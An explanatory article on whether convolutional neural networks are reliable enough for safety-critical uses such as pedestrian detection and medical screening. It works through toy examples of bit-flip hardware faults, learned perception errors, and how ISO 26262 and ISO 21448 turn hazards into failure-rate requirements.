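# Are convolutional networks reliable enough for critical applications? Evaluating failure modes before deployment

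## What convolutional networks compute and how they can fail

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program for analyzing images. It slides small grids of learned numbers, called filters, over a picture, passes the results through more layers of the same kind, and produces an output such as a class name, a box around an object or a label for every pixel. CNNs became standard in computer vision after 2012, when the network AlexNet clearly beat all earlier methods on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, has since spread to medical imaging, self-driving vehicles and avionics. In these safety-critical uses, a failure can injure people or damage property or the environment.

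The reliability of a CNN in a critical application depends on two largely unrelated kinds of failure. The chip can make arithmetic errors, or the network can give a wrong answer even when the arithmetic is correct.

### From a patch of pixels to a class

Take a patch of 4×4 pixels with brightness from 0 (black) to 9 (white). It has a bright vertical stripe in its third column.

```
patch           filter         convolution    after ReLU    after pooling
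1  2  9  3      -1  0  1        24  -1         24  0         24
1  2  9  1      -1  0  1        22  -3         22  0
0  2  8  1      -1  0  1
1  3  7  2
```

Lay the 3×3 filter over the top-left corner of the patch, multiply each pixel by the filter number on top of it, and add up the nine products: −1 + 0 + 9 − 1 + 0 + 9 + 0 + 0 + 8 = 24. Move the filter one pixel to the right and the sum is −1. The two positions one row down give 22 and −3. That is a convolution. This particular filter subtracts the left column of its window from the right one, so a large positive number marks a place where the image gets brighter from left to right. (A real layer also adds a constant, the bias, to every sum. Here it is zero.)

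The network then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block (here 24). This shrinks the map and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object.

After many rounds of this, a fully connected layer turns whatever remains into one score per class. Each score is a weighted sum of all the remaining numbers plus a bias. In this toy network only the 24 remains, so with three classes the last layer might compute:

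- pedestrian: 0.15 × 24 + 0.4 = 4.0
- cyclist: 0.05 × 24 + 0.8 = 2.0
- empty road: −0.05 × 24 + 2.2 = 1.0

Softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_i is the score of class i. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the result is 0.844 for pedestrian, 0.114 for cyclist and 0.042 for empty road. People tend to read the 0.844 as the network's confidence, but nothing in the formula ties it to how often the network is right. The formula also shares out the whole of 1 among the listed classes whatever the picture is, so a photograph of a sofa would get three numbers that sum to one as well.

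Training adjusts the filters until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) shows that first-layer filters often come to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The lecture also works out the size of a small but realistic layer, with ten 5×5 filters applied to a colour image of 32×32 pixels. The layer has 760 learned numbers, called weights (strictly, weights and biases), which stay the same for every image. It uses 768,000 multiplications and additions to produce 10,240 outputs, called activations, which the network computes anew for each image. Since each filter is applied at 1,024 positions, one wrong weight can spoil 1,024 activations in that layer alone.

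The network described so far is a classifier, which assigns one label to each image. A detector returns a list of objects, each with a box, a class and a score. SSD, a well-known detector, predicts boxes and class probabilities in a single pass, and a later step removes overlapping duplicates. A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel. A classifier can only name the wrong class, but a detector can also miss an object, report one that isn't there or put the box in the wrong place, so its tests need to cover these errors too.

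### Where CNNs are still in use

CNNs no longer lead computer vision as a whole. Li and colleagues date CNNs' dominance to roughly 2012 to 2020 and write that since then "Transformers have taken over". A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should contribute to the representation of every other patch, however distant. A convolution combines only neighbouring pixels, so a CNN needs many layers before distant parts of an image can affect each other.

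Cars show a split. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, describe a benchmark for in-vehicle computers and explain their choice of networks. For the lower levels of driving automation they picked two CNNs, SSD for detection and DeepLabv3+ for segmentation. Newer models cost too much computation for these systems, vehicles take a long time to develop, and a manufacturer has to verify the safety of a new model before using it. For level 3 and above, where the car drives itself under limited conditions, they picked BEVFormer, a transformer that merges six camera images into one view from above. But BEVFormer too begins with a ResNet50, a CNN, which turns each camera image into features for the transformer to combine. An assessor of the newer system therefore still has a CNN to assess. (The benchmark models are meant to be representative. They are not a census of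 what is on the road.)

On small embedded boards and phones, CNNs and vision transformers compete more closely than they used to. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) lists MobileNet, ResNet and other CNNs as the commonly benchmarked designs and treats vision transformers as recent research. Engineers are still shrinking CNNs for such hardware. *Towards Efficient Convolutional Neural Network for Embedded Hardware via Multi-Dimensional Pruning* (2026) removes redundant parts of a network and times the result on three NVIDIA Jetson boards. In one case, pruning cut the arithmetic by 57% and accuracy rose slightly.

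Transformers have caught up with convolutional networks on the benchmarks, though. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026) compares a small transformer, EfficientFormer-L1, with the CNN MobileNetV2. Both take 1.6 milliseconds per image on an iPhone 12. The transformer classifies 79.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.7% for MobileNetV2, but has nearly twice as many weights. *MicroViTv2* (2026) reports that its model balances accuracy, speed and energy use better than convolutional rivals on a Jetson board. *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) describes applications of small transformers in smart doorbells and cashierless checkouts, along with hybrids such as MobileViT that combine the two designs.

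Medical research has moved more slowly. Of 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 115 used CNNs and 25 used transformers, including 17 that combined the two. Most of the transformer studies date from 2024 onwards. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* covers 213 studies. U-Net, a CNN for outlining regions, was the most common family, with 41 studies. Transformers had 20 and were growing fastest. Counts of papers, however, are a poor guide to what clinics have bought. In *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, nearly all the systems used deep learning and most of the named designs were CNNs, but only five of 20 studies reported any regulatory approval.

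### What the chip does

Most chips compute a convolution as a matrix multiplication rather than with a sliding window, because matrix multiplication is what the hardware does fastest. In the toy example, each of the four window positions becomes a row of nine pixels, and the filter becomes a column of nine weights. Multiplying the 4×9 matrix by the 9×1 column gives 24, −1, 22 and −3 in one operation, and each further filter adds one more column. Real layers have longer rows. NVIDIA's *Convolutional Layers User's Guide* describes a 3×3 filter over 128 channels (128 stacked maps from the previous layer), where each output is the dot product of two vectors of 1,152 numbers.

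Matrix multiplication is the basic operation of Google's TPU, the tensor cores in NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and several other accelerators (*Characterizing and Demystifying the Implicit Convolution Algorithm on Commercial Matrix-Multiplication Accelerators*, 2021). NVIDIA's library also includes convolution methods based on Fourier and similar transforms, but matrix multiplication made up 70% to 86% of all operations in the networks that Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues tested on GPUs (*Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model*, 2022). A hardware test of a CNN is therefore largely a test of matrix multiplication.

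On a GPU, blocks of weights and activations move from the large global memory to a small shared memory, and then to registers next to the arithmetic units. NVIDIA's *CUTLASS Convolution* describes this route in detail. Dedicated accelerators have a similar memory hierarchy. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) describes a general design in which the accelerator copies data from external memory (DRAM) into a global buffer on the chip, and then to an array of processing elements. Each element has a multiplier, an adder and its own small buffers for image values, filter weights and partial sums.

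A value can be corrupted at any of these stops, and the location determines how long the error lasts. A corrupted weight in main memory affects every image until the weight is reloaded or repaired, while a corrupted activation is usually gone by the next frame.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, whether internal or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or judged cause of an error. A fault may lie dormant, and many errors never reach the output.

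The toy network shows why. Suppose a high-energy particle hits the chip and flips one stored bit, leaving the circuit itself intact. Engineers call this a soft error, although in the vocabulary above it is a fault. Much depends on where it lands:

- If the flip turns the −3 into some other negative number, ReLU replaces it with zero as before and nothing changes downstream.
- If it hits the 24 before pooling, the damage is small. In plain binary 24 is 11000, and losing the leading bit leaves 8. Pooling now picks the 22, and the output is still "pedestrian", at 0.807 instead of 0.844.
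- If the same bit flips just after pooling, the last layer receives the 8. The scores become 1.6, 1.2 and 1.8, and the output is "empty road".

In the last case, the flipped bit is the fault, the value of 8 instead of 24 is the error, and the output "empty road" when a pedestrian is present is the failure. Whether a score of 0.807 instead of 0.844 is also a failure depends on how the rest of the system uses the score.

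Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues sort the outcomes of a transient hardware fault in much the same way. The fault may be masked, with no effect on the output. It may crash the program or force a reboot, which is disruptive but visible. In their experiments, a watchdog program restarted software that had stopped responding. The program may also finish normally but produce a wrong output with no warning, which is called a silent data corruption (SDC). They call an SDC tolerable if the classification or detection stays the same and critical if it changes. Paolo Rech, a co-author, shows both kinds in slides on neutron experiments where the correct output was a person at 99%. In one corrupted run the detection shifted slightly but still showed a person, and in another the person was no longer detected.

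Two early studies examined this kind of fault in CNNs. *A Reliability Study on CNNs for Critical Embedded Systems* (Neggaz, Ribalta and colleagues, 2018) investigated how well CNNs inherently tolerate errors in the processing elements or memories. *Are CNNs reliable enough for critical applications?*, an exploratory study from 2020, investigated how bit flips across a network's parameters affect CNNs on hardware with limited resources.

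### Correct arithmetic, wrong answer

If a pale lamp post replaces the pedestrian and produces the same bright stripe, the toy network outputs "pedestrian" with a score of 0.844, even though every multiplication is correct. A confident error is a wrong answer with a high score, produced by hardware that is working correctly.

Networks that detect acute aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, are a less artificial example. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* covers only CNNs, mostly developed on data from a single centre. In one study, performance dropped when the researchers moved from internal to external data. The review points to differences in patients, equipment and clinical routine, which can explain the drop without a hardware fault. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift.

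Safety standards distinguish faults from gaps in the training data, and it is clearer to follow them, although under the 2004 definitions such a gap could also be called a fault introduced during development. According to the National Academies, functional safety standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles deal with faults and malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns cases where the system works as designed but meets a situation beyond its capabilities, or where someone misuses it in a foreseeable way.

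Soft errors and learned errors need different remedies. A manufacturer can run the same network on two chips and compare the results, which Li, Hari and colleagues note is an effective though expensive defence against soft errors. This would very probably catch the error that made a person vanish in Rech's example. It wouldn't catch the lamp post error, because two working chips would both classify the lamp post as a pedestrian. Once the system is in use, there are also no correct answers to compare its results against, which is why, as *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) points out, such errors are hard to detect even in highly accurate networks. More varied training images might fix the lamp post error, but they wouldn't prevent soft errors.

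## Deciding which failures matter and how rare they must be

Soft errors and learned errors need different tests, but an assessor can learn little from any test without knowing which wrong outputs could hurt someone and how rare those outputs must be. The National Academies define safety risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe, in this sense, when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to negotiate that level because measurement alone can't determine it, and it differs for the same aircraft in commercial and military service.

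### From a hazard to a requirement

Take a car with a forward-facing camera and a CNN that looks for pedestrians in the images, 30 times a second. When the network reports a pedestrian in the car's path, the car brakes on its own. A human is driving and can brake too. Before testing this detector, an assessor would write down four things:

- The hazard: the car hits a pedestrian it could have stopped for.
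- The operating conditions (the industry's term is operational design domain, or ODD): town streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h.
- The harmful output: no detection of a pedestrian in the car's path, for so long that the car can no longer stop.
- The tolerable rate: how many times per hour of driving this may happen.

The assessor needs a second set of entries for braking when nobody is there, because the car behind may not stop in time.

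In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did a similar exercise for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. A radar finds an object on a collision course, and a CNN called YOLOv5 determines whether it is a pedestrian. The safety case was large even though the operating conditions were deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

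Their hazard workshop identified the same two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is very severe, but the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, is somewhat less severe, though it can kill, and the driver can't counteract it. So it isn't obvious which error a designer should work harder to avoid.

### Why accuracy is not a requirement

Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path in one frame out of 10,000. A detector that never reports anyone is useless, but it is 99.99% accurate. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, and this detector raises no false alarms and has only one pedestrian to miss in every 10,000 frames.

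An assessor therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of error, and records that distinguish between them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a classifier's failures but not their direction. Even an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

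SMIRK's network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and produce at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m. The first percentage is of pedestrians and the second is of images, so the two limits can't be compared directly. The false-positive limit applies only when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, and further checks follow before the car brakes. The same limit would be far too loose for a detector that could trigger the brakes on any frame, because at 30 frames a second it would allow 108 false detections an hour.

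How serious it is to miss a pedestrian also depends on distance. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue that missing someone in a distant crowd is less serious than missing someone right in front of the car. They set the boundary at the distance an automatic brake needs at 30 km/h. On a slippery road, the car travels 4 m during 0.4 seconds of processing and another 12 m while braking. Adding a 2 m safety margin and 4 m for the part of the car ahead of its rear axle gives 22 m. The same formula gives about 45 m at 50 km/h, the top speed for the example detector.

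Common benchmarks use different criteria. The usual test subset of CityPersons, a collection of street images, includes only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which this rule excludes a person standing directly in front of the vehicle. Scores also depend heavily on the subset. F2DNet, one of the detectors they list, has an average miss rate of 8.7% on the usual subset and 32.6% on pedestrians who are less than 65% visible. False alarms vary in importance too, since a second box around a real pedestrian does much less harm than a box around nothing.

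One way to build such differences into a score is to weight each object by how dangerous it would be to miss it. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a safety-weighted recall, which is roughly

weighted recall = (total criticality of the detected objects) / (total criticality of all objects present)

Suppose a pedestrian stepping off the kerb 15 m ahead has a criticality of 0.9, and another on the pavement 80 m away has 0.1. A detector that finds only one of them has an ordinary recall of 50%, but its weighted recall is 90% if it finds the near one and 10% if it finds the far one. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) applies the same idea during training, with weights based on time to collision, and reports fewer misses in the critical zone with robust performance overall. The weights are a judgment,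 so an assessor should ask who set them. A distant pedestrian can become a near one within seconds, so a low weight is only reasonable if the detector finds that person as the car approaches.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics, turns such judgments into a grade for each hazardous event, meaning a hazard in a particular driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights going out on a dark, winding country road. The same failure at noon in a car park would be a different event with a much lower grade. The assessor rates each event for severity of injury (S0 to S3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (E0 to E4), and controllability, from C0, where anyone can avert the harm, to C3, where hardly anyone can.

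The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer as long as none is zero. If the sum is 6 or less, ordinary quality management is enough.

| Sum of the three ratings | Level | Limit on random hardware failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | ASIL A | none |
| 8 | ASIL B | 100 FIT |
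| 9 | ASIL C | 100 FIT |
| 10 | ASIL D | 10 FIT |

Suppose a hardware fault makes the example detector miss a pedestrian. Severity is S3, and exposure is E4 because driving in town is routine. If an attentive driver could easily brake instead, controllability is C1, the sum is 8 and the event is ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the same miss by the same network is ASIL D. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has published a full analysis of this type for automated lane centering.

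The level determines how rigorous the development has to be and sets the hardware limits in the table (Texas Instruments, 2020). One FIT ("failure in time") is one failure in a billion hours, so 10 FIT is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous running. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes this rate as an average over the item's operational lifetime. The item is the whole function, so the 10 FIT limit covers the camera, the processor and the power supply together. For ASIL D, Texas Instruments also lists a required single-point fault metric of at least 99%, which means that at most 1% of the hardware's failure rate may come from single faults that lead to the hazard with no protection in between.

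None of this limits errors of perception. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* defines the metric as an estimated rate of hazards due to random hardware failures, and Rajaram (2020) notes that the calculation excludes systematic failures. A learned error, such as taking a lamp post for a pedestrian, is systematic, so a manufacturer could meet the 10 FIT limit even if its detector missed every pedestrian in a dark coat.

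### Triggering conditions

Those errors fall under ISO 21448, which calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. (A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI.)

An insufficiency has no effect until the car meets a situation that exposes it, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition. *PCICF* (2025) cites the case of detection software that ignores a skateboarder because the skateboarder moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. The insufficiency is what the software learned about speed, and the triggering condition is a fast person on a board. A CNN that processes one frame at a time can't measure speed, so this weakness would have to lie in a network that takes several frames or in the software that tracks objects over time. For the toy network, which can't tell a stripe from a person, a pale lamp post is a triggering condition.

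The developer has to search for triggering conditions systematically, test the system on the ones it knows, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the arithmetic that the standard offers:

rate of hazardous behaviour = frequency of the trigger × probability of hazardous behaviour given the trigger

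If a skateboarder crosses the car's path once every 1,000 hours and the system misses one in 50, it misses one every 50,000 hours. This single triggering condition produces 2 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, which is 2,000 times the ASIL D hardware limit.

ISO 21448 sets no fixed target like 10 FIT, so the developer has to derive one from a benchmark. In the standard's example for emergency braking, which Betschinske and colleagues work through, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year gives the average distance between collisions.

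This limit is stricter than it needs to be, because most false braking ends without a collision. The developer can therefore divide the tolerable rate of collisions by the probability that a false braking leads to one. That probability is a product of three factors, much like the three scales of ISO 26262: the chance that the circumstances are dangerous, the chance that nobody can then avert the harm, and the chance that the harm is severe enough to count. Suppose, with invented figures, that humans cause one rear-end collision every 5 million km, that another car is close behind in 30% of false brakings, and that its driver fails to stop in 20% of those cases. If every collision counts, 6% of false brakings do harm, and the system may brake falsely once in 300,000 km. At an average of 30 km/h that is once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is ten thousand times as often as the ASIL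 D hardware limit. (How much driving it takes to demonstrate a rate like this is a statistical question of its own.)

The calculation gives a limit for the whole vehicle. For self-driving cars, ISO 21448 recommends breaking such a limit down into performance figures for each component, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the standard for being vague about how to do this. An assessor who wants a figure for the CNN alone will have to justify it.

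### From failures per hour to errors per frame

Applying the 10⁻⁸ per hour to the network's individual decisions would require an error rate that no vision system comes close to achieving. At 30 frames a second, the example detector makes 30 × 3,600 = 108,000 decisions an hour. Dividing 10⁻⁸ by 108,000 gives about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one wrong frame in eleven trillion.

The division is correct only if every wrong frame is a hazard, and most aren't. Detectors usually feed a tracker, a program that keeps recently detected objects in memory through short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system approaching a stopped car. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash, so in that case the system could miss the car thirteen times in a row without crashing.

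If the detector missed 5% of frames and each miss were independent, the probability of missing any given run of fourteen frames would be 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the fourteen frames instead succeeded or failed together, the probability would be 5%. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, so it is almost useless on its own for judging the danger.

Real errors lie somewhere in between, and they probably cluster. At 50 km/h the car moves only 46 cm between two frames, so a pedestrian who is half hidden behind a van, or dark against a dark wall, is still hard to see in the next frame. Salako and Muhammad likewise treat independence between successive decisions as an approximation at best. A tracker cannot help with a pedestrian the detector has never found.

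The same reasoning applies to hardware faults. A tracker can fill in the single frame spoiled by a bit flip in an activation, but not a long run of missed detections from a corrupted weight.

A better requirement limits runs of errors. SMIRK also has one of this kind, which says that in 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten frames a second, the network may miss a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one image. A detector that missed 7% of frames would fall short. It would stay within the limit in about 96% of sequences if the misses were independent, and in 93% if they came in solid blocks.

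For the example detector, the requirement might set a maximum number of misses per hour in the stated conditions, where a miss means failing for half a second or longer to detect a pedestrian who is in the car's path and less than 55 m away. The 55 m is the 45 m the car needs to stop plus the 7 m it travels in half a second, rounded up. False braking needs its own limit, and the rear-end calculation is a starting point for setting it.

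### What a screening test requires instead

A CNN that screens people for a disease makes one decision per person, so its failure rate should be measured per person, not per hour. The requirement usually covers both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Measuring either one requires a reference standard, which is an accepted way to establish who has the disease, such as a biopsy.

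Suppose 10,000 people are screened for a disease that 100 of them have, using a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The test finds 90 cases and misses ten. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so about 15% of those it flags are ill. Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows a positive result, because giving 495 healthy people a second scan is easier to justify than operating on them. The number of missed cases depends on how common the disease is, so the requirement has to specify the population as well as the sensitivity and specificity.

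Specificity can't be calculated for the pedestrian detector because the calculation requires a count of correct negatives, and a street scene has no definite number of places where the detector correctly reported nobody. Borg and colleagues therefore count false positives per image.

### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

Machine-learning researchers mostly report average benchmark scores, while safety engineers work from hazards and how often each can be tolerated. The National Academies' main finding is that the two communities differ in methods, standards and culture and hardly interact. The Academies believe this has already led to public deployments of systems that nobody had shown to be safe.

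They contrast the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards require of critical subsystems, a difference they call "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The figures are less directly comparable than this suggests. The 5% is a share of images, while the 10⁻⁹ is given without a unit, and the standard they cite, IEC 61508, sets its targets for continuously running systems per hour. In the example detector, a 5% error rate would mean 5,400 wrong frames an hour, but a benchmark score can't show how many of those would be hazards. The number could be anything from almost none to hundreds.

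The National Academies also give a reason for the gap that doesn't depend on those figures, which is that training normally minimizes the average error over all the data. A network can lower that average by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones, but a safety requirement has to hold in the rare cases too. The Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. They recommend that developers list the scenarios within the operating conditions and set an error target for each, with the strictest targets where the harm would be worst.

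The rest of the car should also respond to uncertain results from the vision system. If the system can't identify an object 100 m ahead, the car should slow down and check again from closer up. By the formula in Feifel et al., slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the car's stopping distance from about 45 m to 22 m, which gives the same network more frames in which to detect a pedestrian.

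## How a single bit flip changes a network's output

ISO 26262 limits the rate of hardware faults that lead to a hazard, so an assessor needs to know how often a flipped bit leads to one. That depends largely on the bit's position within its number, and therefore on how the network stores its numbers. Engineers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). For small devices, they often quantize the weights after training, rounding them to a coarser format such as 8-bit integers (INT8).

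### The same weight in two formats

An FP32 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Its value is

value = ± (1 + mantissa) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The weight 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so the memory holds a mantissa of 0.6 and an exponent of 122, which is 01111010 in binary. Flipping one bit gives very different results depending on the bit:

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
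| --- | --- |
| Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Second exponent bit (1 to 0) | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 0.1 |
| Sign bit | −0.05 |
| Top mantissa bit (1 to 0) | 0.034 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which covers nearly all weights in most networks. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. (A weight of 1 or slightly more turns into infinity or into "not a number", the code for an undefined result.)

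An INT8 weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a fixed step. With a step of 0.01, the weight 0.05 is stored as the integer 5, or 00000101 in binary. The leftmost bit counts as −128 and the next one as 64. Flipping the 64 bit gives 69, so the weight becomes 0.69, and flipping the leftmost bit instead gives −123, or −1.23. With this step, no flip can move a weight outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27.

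In the toy network from the first section, the weight 0.05 connects the pooled value of 24 to the class "cyclist". In FP32, flipping this weight's top exponent bit makes the cyclist score too large for the format, so it becomes infinite. "Cyclist" then has the highest score for every image with a positive pooled value, and softmax cannot compute a probability. The mantissa flip is harmless because the output is still "pedestrian", with a probability of 0.875 instead of 0.844. The sign flip raises the probability of "pedestrian" to 0.94.

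The INT8 error is tiny by comparison, but it can still change the classification. With a weight of 0.69, "cyclist" scores 17.4 and "pedestrian" scores 4.0, so the network misclassifies the pedestrian as a cyclist.

### Which bits matter

Experiments on real networks confirm that floating-point numbers are most vulnerable in the exponent. Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, flipped the 32 bits of a weight one at a time in LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Flipping the top exponent bit cut accuracy from 99% to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, held single bits permanently at 0 or 1 in a similar network and in Tiny YOLO, a detector. Every fault they classified as unsafe was in an exponent bit. They counted a fault as unsafe if it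 changed the top result or moved its score by more than 5%, with similar criteria for the detector's objects and boxes.

Opinions differ more on the sign bit. Malekzadeh and Ruospo's groups found it nearly harmless, but both injected faults into randomly chosen weights. Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, went through all the weights of ResNet-56, a much deeper classifier, and looked for the worst single flip. The largest losses of accuracy were:

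| Flipped bit | Input layer | First stack | Second stack | Third stack | Fully connected layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | 28.09% | 6.43% | 2.08% | 0.27% | 0.90% |
| Top exponent bit | 70.19% | 70.19% | 70.19% | 70.19% | 70.19% |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.41% | 0.25% | 0.30% |

Both findings can be right. *SANAI* (2026) estimates how much damage changing each weight of a ResNet-18 could do and finds that the damage is concentrated in the top 1% of weights. A random sample of sign flips would mostly miss these weights. The average over all weights is the right figure for estimating how often flips cause failures, but it doesn't show that a single sign flip can reduce accuracy by 28%.

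The direction of the flip also matters. In floating-point networks, flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits do more harm than flips from 1 to 0, because they make small numbers large. Some engineers have proposed forcing a bit to zero whenever the hardware detects an error in it. In signed integers, however, clearing a bit can make a small negative number large in magnitude. The usual INT8 code for −0.05 is 11111011, and clearing the bit worth 64 changes the weight to −0.69. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviews studies of 8-bit versions of LeNet that reached opposite conclusions about which direction is worse. Its own fault-injection experiments show that neither the direction of the flip nor the distance from zero predicts the damage in every layer and for every kind of data. It identifies the exact definition of the activation function as a factor that earlier work overlooked.

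### What later layers absorb or spread

The error from a wrong weight passes through more layers when the weight is in an early layer than when it is in the last one. Flipping the sign of the top-right weight in the toy network's filter, from 1 to −1, changes the filter's four outputs from 24, −1, 22 and −3 to 6, −7, 4 and −5. ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, as it did before the flip, so two of the four errors disappear. But pooling now passes on 6 instead of 24, and "empty road" gets the highest score.

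In a full-sized network, such an error also spreads across the maps of later layers. Each filter produces one map, so a wrong filter weight corrupts one map in its own layer. The filters of the next layer usually take all the maps as input, so the error can reach every map in that layer. A single wrong activation changes only one value at first, but with 3×3 filters moving one pixel at a time, it can affect a 3×3 block of each map in the next layer and a 5×5 block in the layer after that.

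Several common operations work against this spread, with different limits:

- ReLU limits errors in the negative direction but lets a huge positive number through.
- Max pooling can hide a value that is too small, but one that is too large wins the comparison and goes through.
- Average pooling dilutes an error. In a 2×2 block it divides the excess by four, which is no help against a number like 10³⁷.
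- Zeros in the input of a layer cancel errors in the weights they meet, because a wrong weight times zero is still zero. ReLU produces many such zeros.

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested two changes to LeNet-5 by flipping 20 exponent bits at a time. Average pooling led to fewer severe accuracy drops than max pooling, but accuracy still collapsed in a few runs. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, masked the faults more effectively but lowered fault-free accuracy by 1%. The sigmoid also takes more hardware resources to compute.

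Some kinds of normalization can keep a large error from changing a network's output. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, injected transient faults into a simulated accelerator running four CNNs. Two of them, AlexNet and CaffeNet, have local response normalization after their first two layers, which rescales each activation according to its neighbours. Faults in those two layers rarely changed the result, while the two networks without such normalization showed no comparable drop in how often faults changed the result. Newer networks don't automatically have this protection. Many use batch normalization, whose means and variances are fixed once training ends. A huge activation doesn't change them, so it stays huge.

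In runs of AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, pooling or ReLU masked 84% of the faults in the convolutional layers before they reached the last layer. Whether an error changed the output depended more on the size of the wrong values than on their number. The correct outputs of AlexNet's last layer lay between about −6 and 16. Of the errors that changed the top class, 80% had produced values outside the normal range of their layer, compared with 10% of the harmless errors. In one example, a fault made a network classify a truck as a bird. With FP32, a fault changed AlexNet's top class in 0.38% of cases.

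Whether a deeper network is safer is less clear. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, model a network in which each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by a factor λ² and adds an error ν from flips of its own:

error after L layers = ν × (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2(L−1)))

The total never exceeds 2ν if λ² is 0.5, but it reaches about 187ν after 20 layers if λ² is 1.2. Because the total never falls as layers are added, shallow networks are more reliable under this model. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, the shallowest network, the five-layer ConvNet, was the most vulnerable. The results differ partly because Bacellar and colleagues assume that every layer suffers flips, so more layers bring more faults, whereas Li and colleagues injected one fault per run, which a deeper network has more chances to mask. ConvNet also has no normalization layers.

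### Faults in memory and in arithmetic units

In a 2018 study, Neggaz and colleagues found that CNNs were relatively resilient to errors in a system's processing elements, but that transient faults in its memories caused a "catastrophic degradation of accuracy". The 2020 study *Are CNNs reliable enough for critical applications?* focused on bit flips in the parameters to provide a basis for guidelines on designing more reliable systems.

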